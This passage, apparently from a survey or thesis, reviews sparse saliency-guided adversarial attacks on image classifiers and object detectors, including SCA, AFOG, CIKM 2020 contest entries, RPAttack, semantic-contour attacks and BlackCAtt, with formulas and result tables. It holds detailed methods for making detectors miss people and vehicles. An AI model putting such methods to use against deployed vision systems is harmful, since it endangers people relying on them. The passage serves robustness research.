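The random row is the most useful comparison for judging whether a saliency map is worth computing. FastJSMA succeeded almost six times as often as random selection with the same number of pixels, and its changes were only slightly larger overall. It also did at least as well as plain JSMA, though the weighted version did better. Using only one of the two gradients lowered the success rate to 35.75% or 30.66%, depending on which was used. FastJSMA's success rate ranged from 26.0% with 2 changed pixels to 69.5% with 50.

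On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, FastJSMA succeeded on 54.89% of images by changing 196 pixels, compared with 2.97% when the pixels were chosen at random. The paper again gives this budget as 0.78% of the image, but 196 of 50,176 pixels is 0.39%.

A full Jacobian would take far more computation for a detector. For YOLO26's dense output, it would have 705,600 rows, one for each number in the candidate boxes, instead of ten. An attacker therefore has to sum the outputs into a few totals before taking gradients.

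### Saliency Attack: searching inside a mask

An attacker without gradients can still restrict the search to a promising region of the image. *Saliency Attack* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) does this in a query attack on classifiers. Two earlier transfer attacks took their regions from Grad-CAM and a related method, computed on a surrogate model. Dai and colleagues point out that both the map and the adversarial image then have to transfer to the target model. They instead used a separate model that finds visually prominent objects, and their mask keeps every pixel with a prominence score of at least 0.1.

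Unlike the maps described so far, this kind of saliency map shows what stands out in the picture, regardless of what the attacked model relies on. In an attack on a detector, such a mask could exclude useful context, like the ski poles that help a detector find skis.

The attack divides a 256 × 256 image into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and keeps the parts inside the mask. It shifts the values in one block at a time by a fixed amount, up or down, and queries the model to see how much that helps. If the mask touches 64 of the 256 blocks, this first round takes at most 128 queries. The attack then splits the most effective block into smaller ones, tries reversing the shift in each, and continues with the best one, down to single pixels if the results keep improving. When they stop improving, it returns to the second-best block. If the search fails, it starts again with blocks half the size.

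The mask alone does not make an attack sparse. When Dai and colleagues added it to two existing query attacks, the changes became much less visible with little loss of success, but they still covered almost the whole object. Saliency Attack has no fixed pixel budget. It limits the size of each change and relies on the block search to keep the altered area small. Navaratnarajah describes it as probably the attack most similar to BlackCAtt, which targets detectors, but could not compare the two directly because Saliency Attack is not meant for detectors.

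### GreedyPixel: checking the ranking with queries

If a mask leaves out important pixels, the attack can never use them. A poor ranking does less harm, because the attack can still reach those pixels later. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) ranks an image's pixels by the gradient of a surrogate classifier, then tests them in that order on the target classifier.

At each pixel, the attack shifts red, green and blue up or down by the largest allowed amount, which gives eight combinations. It keeps a change only if the change brings the model closer to a wrong answer. According to Wang and colleagues, trying only the extremes loses little. In 1,000 images made with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on classifiers, they found that about 70% of the changes were at the upper or lower limit.

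One pass over a 32 × 32 image takes 8,192 queries, and a 224 × 224 image would need 401,408. A good ranking lets the attack succeed after a small part of the pass. Wang and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates, which are models trained on attacked images, gave better rankings than ordinary surrogates or a random order.

GreedyPixel still tests one pixel at a time, so it can reach a point where no single change helps, even though changing two pixels together would. Although it uses a surrogate, it isn't strictly a transfer attack, because it also uses the target model's outputs to construct the final image.

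### The Sparse Category-wise Attack on CenterNet

In *Category-wise Attack*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020) applied a gradient ranking to an object detector. They also tested the images from their Sparse Category-wise Attack (SCA) on other detectors. They did not call their ranking a saliency map, but it fits the definition. SCA is therefore one of the few white-box, sparse, saliency-guided attacks on detectors that have been tested for transfer.

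The detector is CenterNet, which produces a heatmap for every class. Each heatmap position has a score for how likely it is to be the centre of an object of that class. The attack first uses the heatmaps to choose which detections to suppress, and later chooses which image pixels to change. It selects every heatmap position that scores above 0.1, which includes the detected centres and other positions that might replace them. *Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection* reports that nearly all of these possible replacements score only slightly below the detection threshold. The attack then handles one class at a time, so all the cars in a street count as a single target.

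To choose image pixels, SCA adapts a method from SparseFool, a sparse attack on classifiers. It first makes a dense adversarial image $x^B$ in which the selected heatmap positions have changed class. Around that image, it treats the boundary between the right and wrong class as flat:

$$w^T(x-x^B)=0$$

Here $w$ is the gradient of the wrong-class scores minus the gradient of the right-class scores, each summed over the selected positions. It is in effect an input-gradient saliency map computed at an image on the boundary instead of at the clean image. A linear solver changes the pixel with the largest absolute weight as far as needed or allowed, then moves on to the next largest, and stops when it reaches the boundary.

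Suppose three pixels have weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the clean image is 30 units short of the boundary, and no pixel may change by more than 40. Raising the first pixel by 40 covers 20 units. Lowering the second by 40 covers another 8, and raising the third by 20 covers the last 2. With a limit of 60, the first pixel could cover all 30 units alone. Liao and colleagues also found in practice that a looser limit on each change led to fewer changed pixels and a faster attack.

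The real boundary is curved, so the attack then runs the detector again, drops the heatmap positions it has suppressed, and repeats the procedure for the rest.

Liao and colleagues tested SCA on CenterNet models with two backbones, using COCO and PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 classes. They also built a dense version of the attack, which changes more than 99% of the pixels.

| CenterNet backbone and dataset | Clean mAP | mAP under SCA | Average share of pixels SCA changed | mAP under the dense version |
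|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, VOC | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.22% | 0.07 |
| DLA-34, VOC | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.27% | 0.05 |
| ResNet-18, COCO | 0.29 | 0.027 | 0.39% | 0.002 |
| DLA-34, COCO | 0.37 | 0.030 | 0.65% | 0.002 |

The sparse attack did nearly as much damage as the dense one but took 20 to 216 seconds per image, compared with 0.3 to 2.4 for the dense attack. Small objects were easier to attack than large ones. Liao and colleagues suggest this is because a large object has more high-scoring heatmap positions, all of which the attack must suppress.

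The average shares of changed pixels reported for SCA look too low. In the paper's 18 example images, the share ranges from 2.00% to 11.72% and averages 4.7%, about seven times the highest average in the table, 0.65%. Even if the table counted colour values and the examples counted whole pixels, the two could differ by at most a factor of three, which would raise 0.65% to only 1.95%. The examples may be unusual, but the paper doesn't explain the difference, so SCA is weak evidence that changing less than 1% of the pixels is enough.

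The CenterNet attack was also not compared with one on randomly chosen pixels, as FastJSMA was. The results show that a sparse attack can defeat CenterNet, but not how much of its success comes from the ranking.

### Do SCA's images fool other detectors?

To test transfer, Liao and colleagues saved the attacked images as JPEG files, reloaded them and ran other detectors on them. The next table covers the images they generated using the DLA-34 version of CenterNet for VOC.

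| Detector tested | Clean mAP | mAP on SCA images | mAP on dense images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterNet, DLA-34 (the surrogate) | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| CenterNet, ResNet-18 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| CenterNet, ResNet-101 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| SSD300 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

JPEG compression made the sparse attack much weaker. SCA reduced the surrogate's score to 0.11 before compression, but only to 0.41 after it. Compression barely weakened the dense attack. Even so, the SCA images degraded all four other detectors, including the two-stage Faster R-CNN, more than the dense ones did.

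Liao and colleagues measure transfer as the relative mAP drop on the target detector divided by the drop on the surrogate. For Faster R-CNN, this ratio is 0.82 for SCA and 0.28 for the dense attack. The ratio exaggerates SCA's advantage because compression weakened SCA on the surrogate, which reduced the denominator. The relative drops on the target were 38% for SCA and 25% for the dense attack. Using SCA's uncompressed result on the surrogate as the denominator would lower its ratio to about 0.44.

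The choice of surrogate had a large effect on transfer. SCA images built on the ResNet-18 version of CenterNet reduced mAP only to 0.55 on Faster R-CNN and 0.70 on SSD300. Liao and colleagues suggest that the more accurate DLA-34 model produces heatmaps more concentrated on the objects. On COCO, the DLA-34 images cut the mAP of CornerNet, which also finds objects by key points, from 0.43 to 0.12. The dense version of the attack cut it to 0.13.

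These tests do not show that sparse changes transfer better in general. The two attacks had different limits on their changes, and JPEG compression alters pixels all over an image, so the changes were no longer strictly sparse when the images reached the other detectors.

### AFOG: a weight that the attack learns

JSMA and SCA compute their maps from gradients with a fixed formula. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) introduces AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient), a white-box attack on detectors that learns its own map. AFOG changes about 97% of an image's pixels when attacking transformer detectors, so its results can show whether guidance helps an attack but not how few pixels are enough.

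AFOG builds its image from two grids of numbers, a perturbation $P$ and an attention map $A$:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\Pi_\epsilon(x+A\odot P)$$

The operation $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps the total change within the budget $\epsilon$, which is 8 on the 0–255 scale. At the start, the attention map $A$ is 1 everywhere and $P$ is random. Over ten rounds, the attack adjusts both in the direction that worsens the detector's boxes and labels. The attack's attention map is separate from the attention weights inside a transformer.

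The gradient for $A$ at a pixel is the image gradient there multiplied by $P$. Suppose $P$ is +5 at two pixels, and brightening the first worsens detection while brightening the second improves it. The weight in $A$ then rises at the first pixel and falls at the second, which dampens the change that works against the attack until $P$ has had time to reverse. The map therefore reflects how well the current perturbation is working, whereas a Grad-CAM map of the clean image stays the same throughout an attack.

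Yahn and colleagues found that the map usually highlights the main objects first and then spreads to their surroundings, sometimes to unexpected places such as the sky above a boat. In two failed attacks on DETR, the map highlighted the wrong pixels. One map gave a lot of weight to a distant person, and the attack produced many false detections there. The other gave almost no weight to a fire hydrant, which DETR still detected. Maps for the same photograph can also differ between detectors, which may hinder transfer.

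The attack greatly reduced the COCO mAP of all twelve transformer detectors in the study. DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone fell from 42.1 to 4.1, and a DINO model with the large Swin backbone fell from 56.8 to 7.3. DETA, the most resistant, fell from 62.9 to 25.6. A vanishing version of the attack, which pushes the detector towards returning no boxes, left all twelve at 5.1 or below.

Yahn and colleagues ran AFOG with and without the learned map to measure its value. The map improved the attack by 15.1% on average. The largest improvement was 30.6%, on the detector InternImage. These percentages are relative reductions in the mAP that remains after the attack, so the absolute gain is small. InternImage's mAP is 56.9 on clean images and 7.3 under AFOG. Without the map, it would have been about 10, so the unweighted attack already caused most of the drop.

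On convolutional detectors, AFOG, which learns its map, didn't consistently beat TOG, an earlier gradient attack without a learned map. TOG reduced YOLOv3 to an mAP of 0.56, while AFOG only reduced it to about 2. AFOG did slightly better than TOG on SSD300 and Faster R-CNN. The AFOG study doesn't test a fixed Grad-CAM or gradient map in place of the learned one, so it doesn't show whether learning the map helps enough to justify the extra work.

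Changing the attack's target inside the detector can help more than weighting the pixels. *Corrupting Attention* uses the same budget and ten rounds as AFOG, but does not weight the pixels. It selects the positions inside detected boxes and scrambles the transformer's own attention there. This reduced the scores of DETR from 42.1 to 0.97 and the DINO model from 56.8 to 1.44. Like SCA, it uses the detections to choose internal targets, but its changes are dense.

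### AFOG after resizing

AFOG resizes an image before attacking it, so the attacked image can differ in size from the original. Winter and colleagues tested the effect of resizing the attacked image back to its original dimensions. They used DETR on VOC images and allowed pixel values to change by up to 30 on the 0–255 scale, almost four times the limit that Yahn and colleagues used.

| Image given to DETR | mAP |
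|---|---|
| Clean | 80.3% |
| AFOG, at the attacked size | 13.23% |
| AFOG, resized to the original dimensions | 66.56% |

Resizing restored about four fifths of the lost accuracy. Winter and colleagues concluded that the perturbation was too brittle to transfer well and left AFOG out of their benchmark. Yahn and colleagues' results still apply to an attacker who can feed an image straight into the model at the attacked size. An attacker who has to submit an ordinary photograph at its original size would do much worse.

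Resizing may weaken a sparse attack even more. If resizing averages each 2 × 2 group of pixels into one, a change of 100 to a single pixel shrinks to 25, while a change of 8 to all four pixels stays at 8. Enlarging the image again spreads the remaining change across neighbouring pixels, so it becomes weaker and less sparse. Liao and colleagues tested SCA under JPEG compression but not under resizing.

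## Can simple shapes or object outlines replace a saliency map?

A detector's boxes show roughly where each object is, and a segmentation model, which assigns every pixel to an object or to the background, can trace the object's edge. An attacker can therefore put a cross, a grid or an outline on an object without computing a saliency map. Several entries in a 2020 contest used attacks of this kind, and some of them beat an entry that used a saliency map.

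### The 2020 contest

Alibaba and Tsinghua University ran the Adversarial Challenge on Object Detection for CIKM 2020, a computer science conference. According to *Efficient Warm Restart Adversarial Attack for Object Detection* (Liu, Zhu and Huang, 2020), 1,701 teams took part. They had to make detectors miss the objects in about 1,000 COCO photographs, each resized to 500 × 500 pixels. In each photograph, they could change up to 5,000 pixels (2%) by any amount, in at most ten connected patches.

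The teams had the weights of YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN. The organisers also scored the images on two detectors that the teams could not see, so the contest included a transfer test. On each detector, an image earned

$$S=\Big(2-\frac{\text{changed pixels}}{5000}\Big)\times\Big(1-\frac{\min(B,B')}{B}\Big)$$

where $B$ is the number of boxes on the clean image and $B'$ the number on the attacked one. If an attack changes 2,500 pixels and cuts 10 boxes to 2, the score is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The maximum over 1,000 images is 2,000 per detector, or 8,000 for all four.

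The score increases when an attack removes more boxes or changes fewer pixels. An attack that removes every box by changing the full 5,000 pixels scores 1, while one that removes 60% of the boxes by changing 500 pixels scores 1.14. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the attack removed every box.

The limit of ten patches also influenced the entries. Pixels that touch at a corner counted as connected, so a thin line or a whole grid was one patch. The top pixels of a saliency map are often scattered, so an attacker would have to connect or cluster them to stay within the limit.

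### A cross on every box

Bao came fourth with a thin cross centred on each object's box. Bao reasoned that the centre is a weak spot because detectors rely on it to match boxes to objects in training, and because non-maximum suppression tends to delete boxes that are far off-centre.

The cross also spreads its pixels widely. In a box of 200 × 200 pixels, a cross with arms 3 pixels thick uses 1,191 pixels. A solid square with the same number of pixels is about 35 pixels wide. On a feature map whose cells each cover 32 × 32 pixels, the cross typically touches 13 cells, while the square typically touches 4. Bao found that thinner crosses worked better, and varied the thickness with the number of objects in the image.

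With the mask fixed, the attack finds the colours by gradient descent. It uses a separate loss for each detector:

$$L_{\text{YOLO}}=\max_{b,c}\,\text{conf}(b,c),\qquad L_{\text{FRCNN}}=\alpha_1\max_{b,c}P(b,c)+\frac{\alpha_2}{N}\sum_b\max_c P(b,c)$$

Here $b$ is a box, $c$ a class, $N$ the number of boxes and $P$ the probability that the box contains that class. If three boxes have top probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the maximum is 0.9 and the average is 0.6. Lowering the average works on all three boxes at once, rather than one at a time as lowering the maximum does. Bao used the two terms one after the other for Faster R-CNN.

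The total loss is $L_{\text{YOLO}}+L_{\text{FRCNN}}$, so the attack optimises one image against both detectors. It computes gradients through each detector's input resizing, so it takes the resizing into account when choosing colours.

| Detector | Bao's score over 1,000 images | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 | 1,610.03 | 2,000 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1,174.21 | 2,000 |
| Two unseen detectors | 355.69 | 2,000 if an average, 4,000 if a sum |

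Under the formula, the crosses must have removed at least 80% of the boxes and changed no more than 1,950 pixels (0.78%) on average to reach their mean score of 1.61 per image on YOLOv4. On Faster R-CNN, they must have removed at least 59% of the boxes.

Bao does not say whether the score of 355.69 on the two unseen detectors is a sum or an average. The contest's final score added the detectors' scores together, which suggests a sum. The crosses earned 9% of the available points on the unseen detectors if it is a sum, or 18% if it is an average. The transfer was weak compared with the results on the known detectors, although Bao calls it considerable. Other entries in the contest used saliency maps, which Bao had only suggested.

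### Lines and grids against saliency maps

The winning entry, by Liu and colleagues, combined a gradient ranking with simple geometry. They computed the input gradient, changed the highest-ranked pixels, and repeated this on the altered image up to about ten times. They repeated the ranking because some objects respond to an attack earlier than others, so a single ranking at the start would use most of the pixels on the objects that are easiest to suppress. They then joined the chosen pixels with thin lines to reduce the number of patches.

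This sparse, saliency-guided attack on detectors scored 3,761 out of 8,000, and indirect evidence suggests that it transferred between detectors. When Liu and colleagues used only YOLOv4 to build the images, the attack still scored over 2,500. One detector can contribute at most 2,000 points, so more than 500 must have come from detectors that the attack had not used.

A saliency map alone did not guarantee a high ranking. HNM-PGD, which Zhang, Wang and Ruan describe in *Fooling Object Detectors*, came seventeenth with 2,414.87 points. To build its mask, it averages the input gradient over several noisy copies of the image and keeps the pixels that score well above the mean. It then drops any pixel with fewer than half of its neighbours in the mask, which leaves compact blobs.

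After reviewing other top entries, Zhang, Wang and Ruan concluded that lines did more damage than blocks while changing fewer pixels, and that location mattered less. They suggest that this is because a line crosses more of the area that a convolutional network processes. The entries also differed in their losses and in other ways, so the comparison was not controlled.

DPAttack, which came second, used no saliency map. *RPATTACK* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes DPAttack's patches as star-shaped or grid-shaped. DPAttack bases them on the detected objects and concentrates on the candidate boxes it has not yet suppressed. The patches are "diffused", meaning they spread a few pixels over a large area. A solid patch of 70 × 70 pixels uses 4,900 pixels, nearly the whole budget. A grid of three horizontal and three vertical lines, each one pixel thick, spans the same area with 411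 pixels.

*Object Hider* (Zhao, Yan and Wei, 2020) tested both the shape and the location of the patches, and placed them in two ways. One used a heatmap similar to Grad-CAM, but with a separate weight for each position, as in ODAM. The other ran a short attack on the whole image against each of several detectors, then counted the places each attack changed most as votes for where to put the patches.

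| Patches | Placed by heatmap | Placed by vote |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | 1,390 | 1,507 |
| Grids | 1,936 | 2,400 |
| Grids in several sizes | 2,713 | 3,071 |

These scores cover the two known detectors, so the maximum is 4,000. Shape made more difference than location in these results, although Zhao and colleagues call location crucial. Using grids in several sizes roughly doubled the scores, while using the vote instead of the heatmap raised them by 8% to 24%. Some of the gain from grids probably came from combining several attempts at each image. Zhao and colleagues did not test random locations.

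Zhao and colleagues suggest that the vote did better because it made the attack itself part of the choice of location.

| Place | Entry | How it chose locations | Shape of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Liu and colleagues | Input gradient, recomputed several times | Pixels joined by lines |
| 2 | DPAttack | Detected objects | Stars and grids |
| 4 | Bao | Centres of boxes | Thin crosses |
| Top 7 | Object Hider | Heatmap or vote | Grids |
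| 17 | HNM-PGD | Averaged input gradient | Blobs |

### RPAttack: removing pixels that contribute little

Even a grid contains pixels that contribute little to the attack. RPAttack, by Huang and colleagues, removes them while the attack is running, so the remaining pixels can make up for those removed. This sparse white-box attack is guided by input gradients and targets YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN at the same time.

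The program first changes all the pixels inside the boxes until neither detector finds anything, adding up the gradients as it goes. It then returns to the clean image, divides each box into cells and picks the five cells with the largest total gradient. The attack starts on grid lines inside those cells. If any objects are still detected, it adds another patch every 100 steps, at a place chosen using the current gradient.

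Once the number of boxes stops falling, the attack restores every pixel whose change is less than a third of the average change. If three pixels have changed by 90, 60 and 15, the average is 55 and a third of that is about 18, so the pixel that changed by 15 goes back to its original value. At the end, a separate pass restores any pixel whose change has no effect on the result.

On the VOC 2007 test set, RPAttack hid every object from both detectors by changing 0.45% of the pixels on average, or 0.32% after the last pass (600 pixels in a 500 × 375 photograph). On the contest's images, with its limit of ten patches, RPAttack scored 3.15 per image out of a possible 4, compared with 3.00 for DPAttack and 2.76 for Object Hider. Without that limit, it scored 3.57. These results do not show transfer, because Huang and colleagues used both detectors to build the adversarial images and tested no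 others.

They also tested how much the starting locations matter, using only the VOC images of sheep. The table gives the share of boxes each version removed.

| How the attack placed its changes | YOLOv4, any number of patches | Faster R-CNN, any number | YOLOv4, at most ten patches | Faster R-CNN, at most ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 98.5% | 87.7% | 87.4% | 60.4% |
| At the centre of each box | 98.0% | 72.9% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
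| By gradient | 94.3% | 89.2% | 98.9% | 95.0% |
| By gradient, adding and removing pixels | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.3% |

When the attack could use any number of patches, random locations did about as well as locations chosen by the gradient. With at most ten patches, the gradient was much better on Faster R-CNN. A saliency map may therefore help most when the attacker can change only a few connected areas. With a 2% budget of scattered pixels, some will land in useful places anyway.

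Adding and removing pixels during the attack helped more than the choice of starting locations. It removed more boxes and cut the share of changed pixels from 2% to 0.33%, or to 0.62% with the patch limit. But this version also kept using the gradient to find new locations. Huang and colleagues did not try removing pixels from a random start, so the test can't separate the two effects.

### Do strong perturbations gather at outlines?

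In *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (2022), Liang, Wu and colleagues examined the changes made by two dense white-box attacks, DAG on Faster R-CNN and UEA on SSD. The strongest changes clustered along the objects' contours and at a few critical points. The paper shows this in example images but gives no measurements.

They used the observation to narrow the search area of their own query attack. On Faster R-CNN, the smaller area lowered the mAP under attack only from 0.28 to 0.26. But this is weak evidence about contours, because their experiments took the area from the attacked detector's own output and used no separate outline.

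Zhang and colleagues attacked small areas inside, outside and on the outlines of objects in 500 images, and compared how much each attack changed the predictions of nine detectors. Attacks on the outline had the largest effect on all nine, but their lead over attacks inside the object was small. On a scale from 0 to 100, it ranged from 0.3 points for YOLOv3 to 5.0 for a Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone. For every detector except DETR, the difference between attacking inside and outside the object was larger than the difference between attacking its outline and its inside.

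### Adversarial Semantic Contour

Zhang and colleagues built their sparse attack, Adversarial Semantic Contour, on this result. They write the problem as

$$\max_{M,t}\;\log p(\bar y\mid M,t)+\log p(M)\qquad\text{with}\qquad\|M\|_0\le N_0$$

where $M$ is the mask of changed pixels, $t$ the change in colour, $\bar y$ the wrong output that the attacker wants and $N_0$ the pixel budget. The first term rewards fooling the detector. The second is a prior, meaning a preference that the attacker sets in advance, and it favours masks close to the object's outline. A fixed square patch fits the same formula with a prior that allows only one mask.

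For a person, the program first runs a model that segments body parts, so the outline also includes lines between parts, such as an arm and the torso. For other objects, it uses the dataset's own masks. It erodes each mask to leave a thin line.

The attack has two versions. The fixed version keeps the outline and adjusts only the colours, using the detector's gradients. If the detector still finds the object, the optimised version samples new pixels around the outline, adjusts their colours, and repeats both steps. The original outline does not depend on the detector, so it is not a saliency map.

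Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 people in COCO photographs and limited the number of changed pixels to 5% of each person's area. The hand-made patterns in the table had the same number of pixels as the outline. The "strips" run along the middle of each body part. C&W-L0 and PGD0 are sparse attacks from work on classifiers that can change scattered pixels anywhere in the image. C&W-L0 starts with many pixels and removes them step by step, while PGD0 selects a fixed number at every step.

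| Share of people still detected | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN, transformer backbone | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 99.4% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| One square patch | 25.2% | 85.0% | 81.7% | 94.5% |
| 2 × 2 grid | 5.3% | 28.3% | 41.0% | 75.3% |
| Strips | 3.6% | 16.8% | 45.3% | 47.9% |
| Fixed outline | 1.7% | 9.7% | 24.4% | 25.3% |
| C&W-L0 | 2.3% | 13.1% | 29.4% | 46.6% |
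| PGD0 | 8.4% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 21.8% |
| Optimised outline | 0.2% | 2.0% | 10.7% | 5.2% |

The optimised outline did best on all nine detectors tested. Almost any spread-out pattern fooled SSD512 and YOLOv3, which detected fewer than 1% of people when the grid was used. DETR was much harder to fool than its successors DAB-DETR and Deformable DETR. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DETR benefits from using the whole image for each prediction, and that the later models' training loss may also make them more fragile. To hide one person from DETR, the square patch had to cover about 30% of the person's area, whereas the outlines needed less than 3%.

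The outline's lead over the grid depends on how the researchers count pixels. An earlier version of the work, *Adversarial Semantic Contour for Object Detection* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), gave the hand-made patterns at least as many pixels as the outline. On Faster R-CNN, the grid left 12.7% of people detected in that version and 28.3% in the later one, while the fixed outline left 9.7% in both. The outline's lead was therefore 3 points in the earlier version and almost 19 in the later one, probably because the grid had more pixels in the earlier test. With a tighter pixel budget of 3.5%, the lead in the earlier version grew to 11 points (13.4% for the outline against 24.6% for the grid).

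Part of the advantage may come from following the shape of the body, even when the changes are not on its edge, because the strips, which stay inside the body parts, also beat the grid on Faster R-CNN and DETR. For 1,000 COCO objects that were not people, the fixed outline's lead over the grid was much smaller than for people on Faster R-CNN, with 9.4% of objects still detected against 12.1%, but remained large on DETR, with 18.8% against 45.0%.

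Zhang and colleagues also ran the optimised outline only on the images where the fixed outline had failed, so its result combines two attempts, an advantage the other patterns lacked. The fixed outline is a fairer test of the prior. It did about as well as PGD0, which hid more people on five of the nine detectors and fewer on the other four.

### Street scenes and unseen detectors

Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests on two driving datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K. They attacked 1,000 people and vehicles from each and raised the budget to 10% of the object's area. They built new attacks for these images, so they tested a different kind of scene, not transfer between datasets.

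| Share of objects still detected | Faster R-CNN, Cityscapes | Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | DETR, Cityscapes | DETR, BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 grid | 22.9% | 17.5% | 71.8% | 64.6% |
| Fixed outline | 21.4% | 14.8% | 22.4% | 29.6% |
| C&W-L0 | 4.7% | 7.5% | 36.7% | 38.6% |
| PGD0 | 11.5% | 8.7% | 31.4% | 43.7% |
| Optimised outline | 2.9% | 6.5% | 2.1% | 8.0% |

On Faster R-CNN, the fixed outline did only slightly better than the grid and clearly worse than both attacks that scatter pixels freely. On DETR, the outline beat all three. A shape that works well against one detector may therefore be mediocre against another, so a comparison on a single detector could favour either fixed outlines or scattered pixels.

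To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues built adversarial images using three detectors together and tried them on fifteen others, changing about 15% of the object's area. With Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and YOLOv3 as surrogates, the fixed outline lowered the detection rate by 22 percentage points on average, compared with about 15 for the grid and 4 for the square patch. It was the best fixed pattern on every target except CornerNet, where the strips did better. With newer surrogates (YOLOX, DETR and the Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone), the average drop was only 12 points. The target detectors still found most objects in both tests, even though the budget was three times as large as in the COCO white-box tests.

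The optimised outline also remained effective against some simple defences when the attacker took them into account. With no defence, Faster R-CNN detected 2.0% of people, compared with 4.3% with Gaussian smoothing and 7.9% with JPEG compression. Training the detector with a different loss raised the detection rate to 15.7%.

### What a saliency map has to beat

Simple geometry is a strong baseline. A saliency-guided attack should at least beat a grid and a fixed outline that use the same number of pixels, patch limit and method for choosing colours. The test should also include a random selection, which did well on the sheep images.

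Attacks that use simple shapes or outlines still rely on information from the detector. Crosses and grids are usually positioned using the detector's boxes, and all these attacks use its gradients to choose the colours. An outline also requires a segmentation mask, which takes only one run of another model to produce. Outlines limit the changes to the object or its edge, while Navaratnarajah's BlackCAtt can find important pixels outside the box.

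## Can an attacker find the important pixels without seeing inside the detector?

An attacker can find the important pixels from the detector's outputs alone, but it takes thousands of queries per image. D-RISE and ReX both make their saliency maps by hiding parts of an image and running the detector on the rest. Navaratnarajah and two of ReX's developers, Kelly and Chockler, built BlackCAtt (Black-box Causal Attacks), a query attack based on such maps. It finds a minimal set of pixels sufficient for a detection, then concentrates its changes on them.

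BlackCAtt has two versions. One needs only the detector's boxes and labels. The other also uses the confidence scores and can restrict an existing attack to the chosen pixels.

Navaratnarajah tested both on COCO photographs in which the detector reported exactly one object, which made the results easier to analyse. The detectors were a small YOLOv11 model, the two-stage Faster R-CNN and the transformer RT-DETR. They did not all report a single object in the same photographs, so the tests used 5,437 images for YOLO, 2,717 for RT-DETR and fewer than 600 for Faster R-CNN. RT-DETR gave a confidence above 0.91 to 84% of its detections, compared with 24% for YOLO, so some of RT-DETR's apparent robustness may come from its images.

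### How much of the evidence lies outside the box?

For YOLO, 62.45% of the minimal sufficient pixel sets were not fully inside the detection's box. The other two detectors had similar results.

| Detector | Set wholly outside the box | Partly outside | Wholly inside | Average share of the set inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 0.9% | 61.6% | 37.6% | 86% |
| RT-DETR | 6.7% | 56.6% | 36.7% | 81% |
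| Faster R-CNN | 0.4% | 70.0% | 29.6% | 88% |

The last column combines the paper's averages for separate confidence ranges. The Faster R-CNN row is also corrected because its published shares add up to about 106%, apparently from dividing 560 images by 530.

The typical set therefore lies mostly inside the box and extends a little beyond it. For YOLO's most confident detections, 94% of the set's pixels were inside the box, compared with 53% for its least confident. Navaratnarajah also reports a low Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap, of about 0.28 for the confident detections. It is low mainly because the box is much larger than the set. With 94% of the set inside the box, a coefficient of 0.28 means the box is nearly six times as large.

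Pixels outside the box may provide useful context, but they may also be a strip of background that helps the detector locate the object's edge, since this version of ReX has to recover the box as well as the label. We can't tell which from the share of pixels outside the box, because it doesn't measure how far outside they are.

Other experiments confirm that detectors use context. Yamauchi and colleagues trained a detector on a dataset in which 70% of the images had a square marker just outside the object's box, and the detector came to rely on both the object and the marker. They also found an ordinary detector that mistook a dog for a bird because of the sky in the picture.

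An earlier version of ReX for detectors would have missed such evidence because it cut each explanation off at the edge of the box. *You Only Explain Once*, which describes that version and shares all three of BlackCAtt's authors, also counted highlighted pixels outside the box as a fault in Eigen-CAM's maps.

### One quick change, inside or outside

Before building the full attack, Navaratnarajah tried four simple changes on the part of each set inside the box and on the part outside it. Each took one call to the detector, with no refinement. These are the results for removing YOLO's detection:

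| Change | Detections removed, inside | Average area changed (pixels) | Detections removed, outside | Average area changed (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1,241 | 5,083 | 337 | 1,150 |
| Noise | 865 | 3,771 | 358 | 990 |
| Shifting pixels | 543 | 1,758 | 303 | 883 |
| Changing pixel values | 297 | 1,392 | 254 | 768 |

Overall, changes inside the box removed the detection in 7.8% of cases, and changes outside it did so in 3.3%. The successful changes outside the box covered about a third of the area. Both locations worked about equally well for making YOLO report an object that wasn't there.

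The outside pixels caused more removals than their number would suggest. They make up about 14% of an average set but produced 42% as many removals as the inside pixels. However, YOLO's least confident detections, which are the easiest to remove, also have the most pixels outside the box. In one of the paper's examples, a small change outside the box stops YOLO from detecting a cake, but its confidence in the cake was only 0.273 before the change. The study's lowest confidence range starts at 0.25, so a slight drop was probably enough. Navaratnarajah reports that the trends persist after accounting for confidence.

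The results for RT-DETR are unclear because the paper's text and tables disagree. The text gives success rates of 0.10% inside the box and 0.07% outside, with average areas of 163 and 38 pixels. Those areas match the table labelled Faster R-CNN, while the table labelled RT-DETR gives averages of about 4 pixels inside and 17 outside, which reverses the pattern. Smaller changes were therefore enough outside the box for YOLO and one of the other two detectors, but it is unclear which one. Each average comes from only 5 to 18 successful images per type of change.

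### Blending two maps

Both of BlackCAtt's main algorithms try adding noise to the outside part of the pixel set, the inside part and the whole set, and look for the least distorted image that achieves the goal.

The first algorithm, the blended version, adds two ReX maps together. One scores pixels by their responsibility for the detection. For the other, the attacker asks ReX to explain the answer "no detection". With four pixels, the sum might look like this:

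| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
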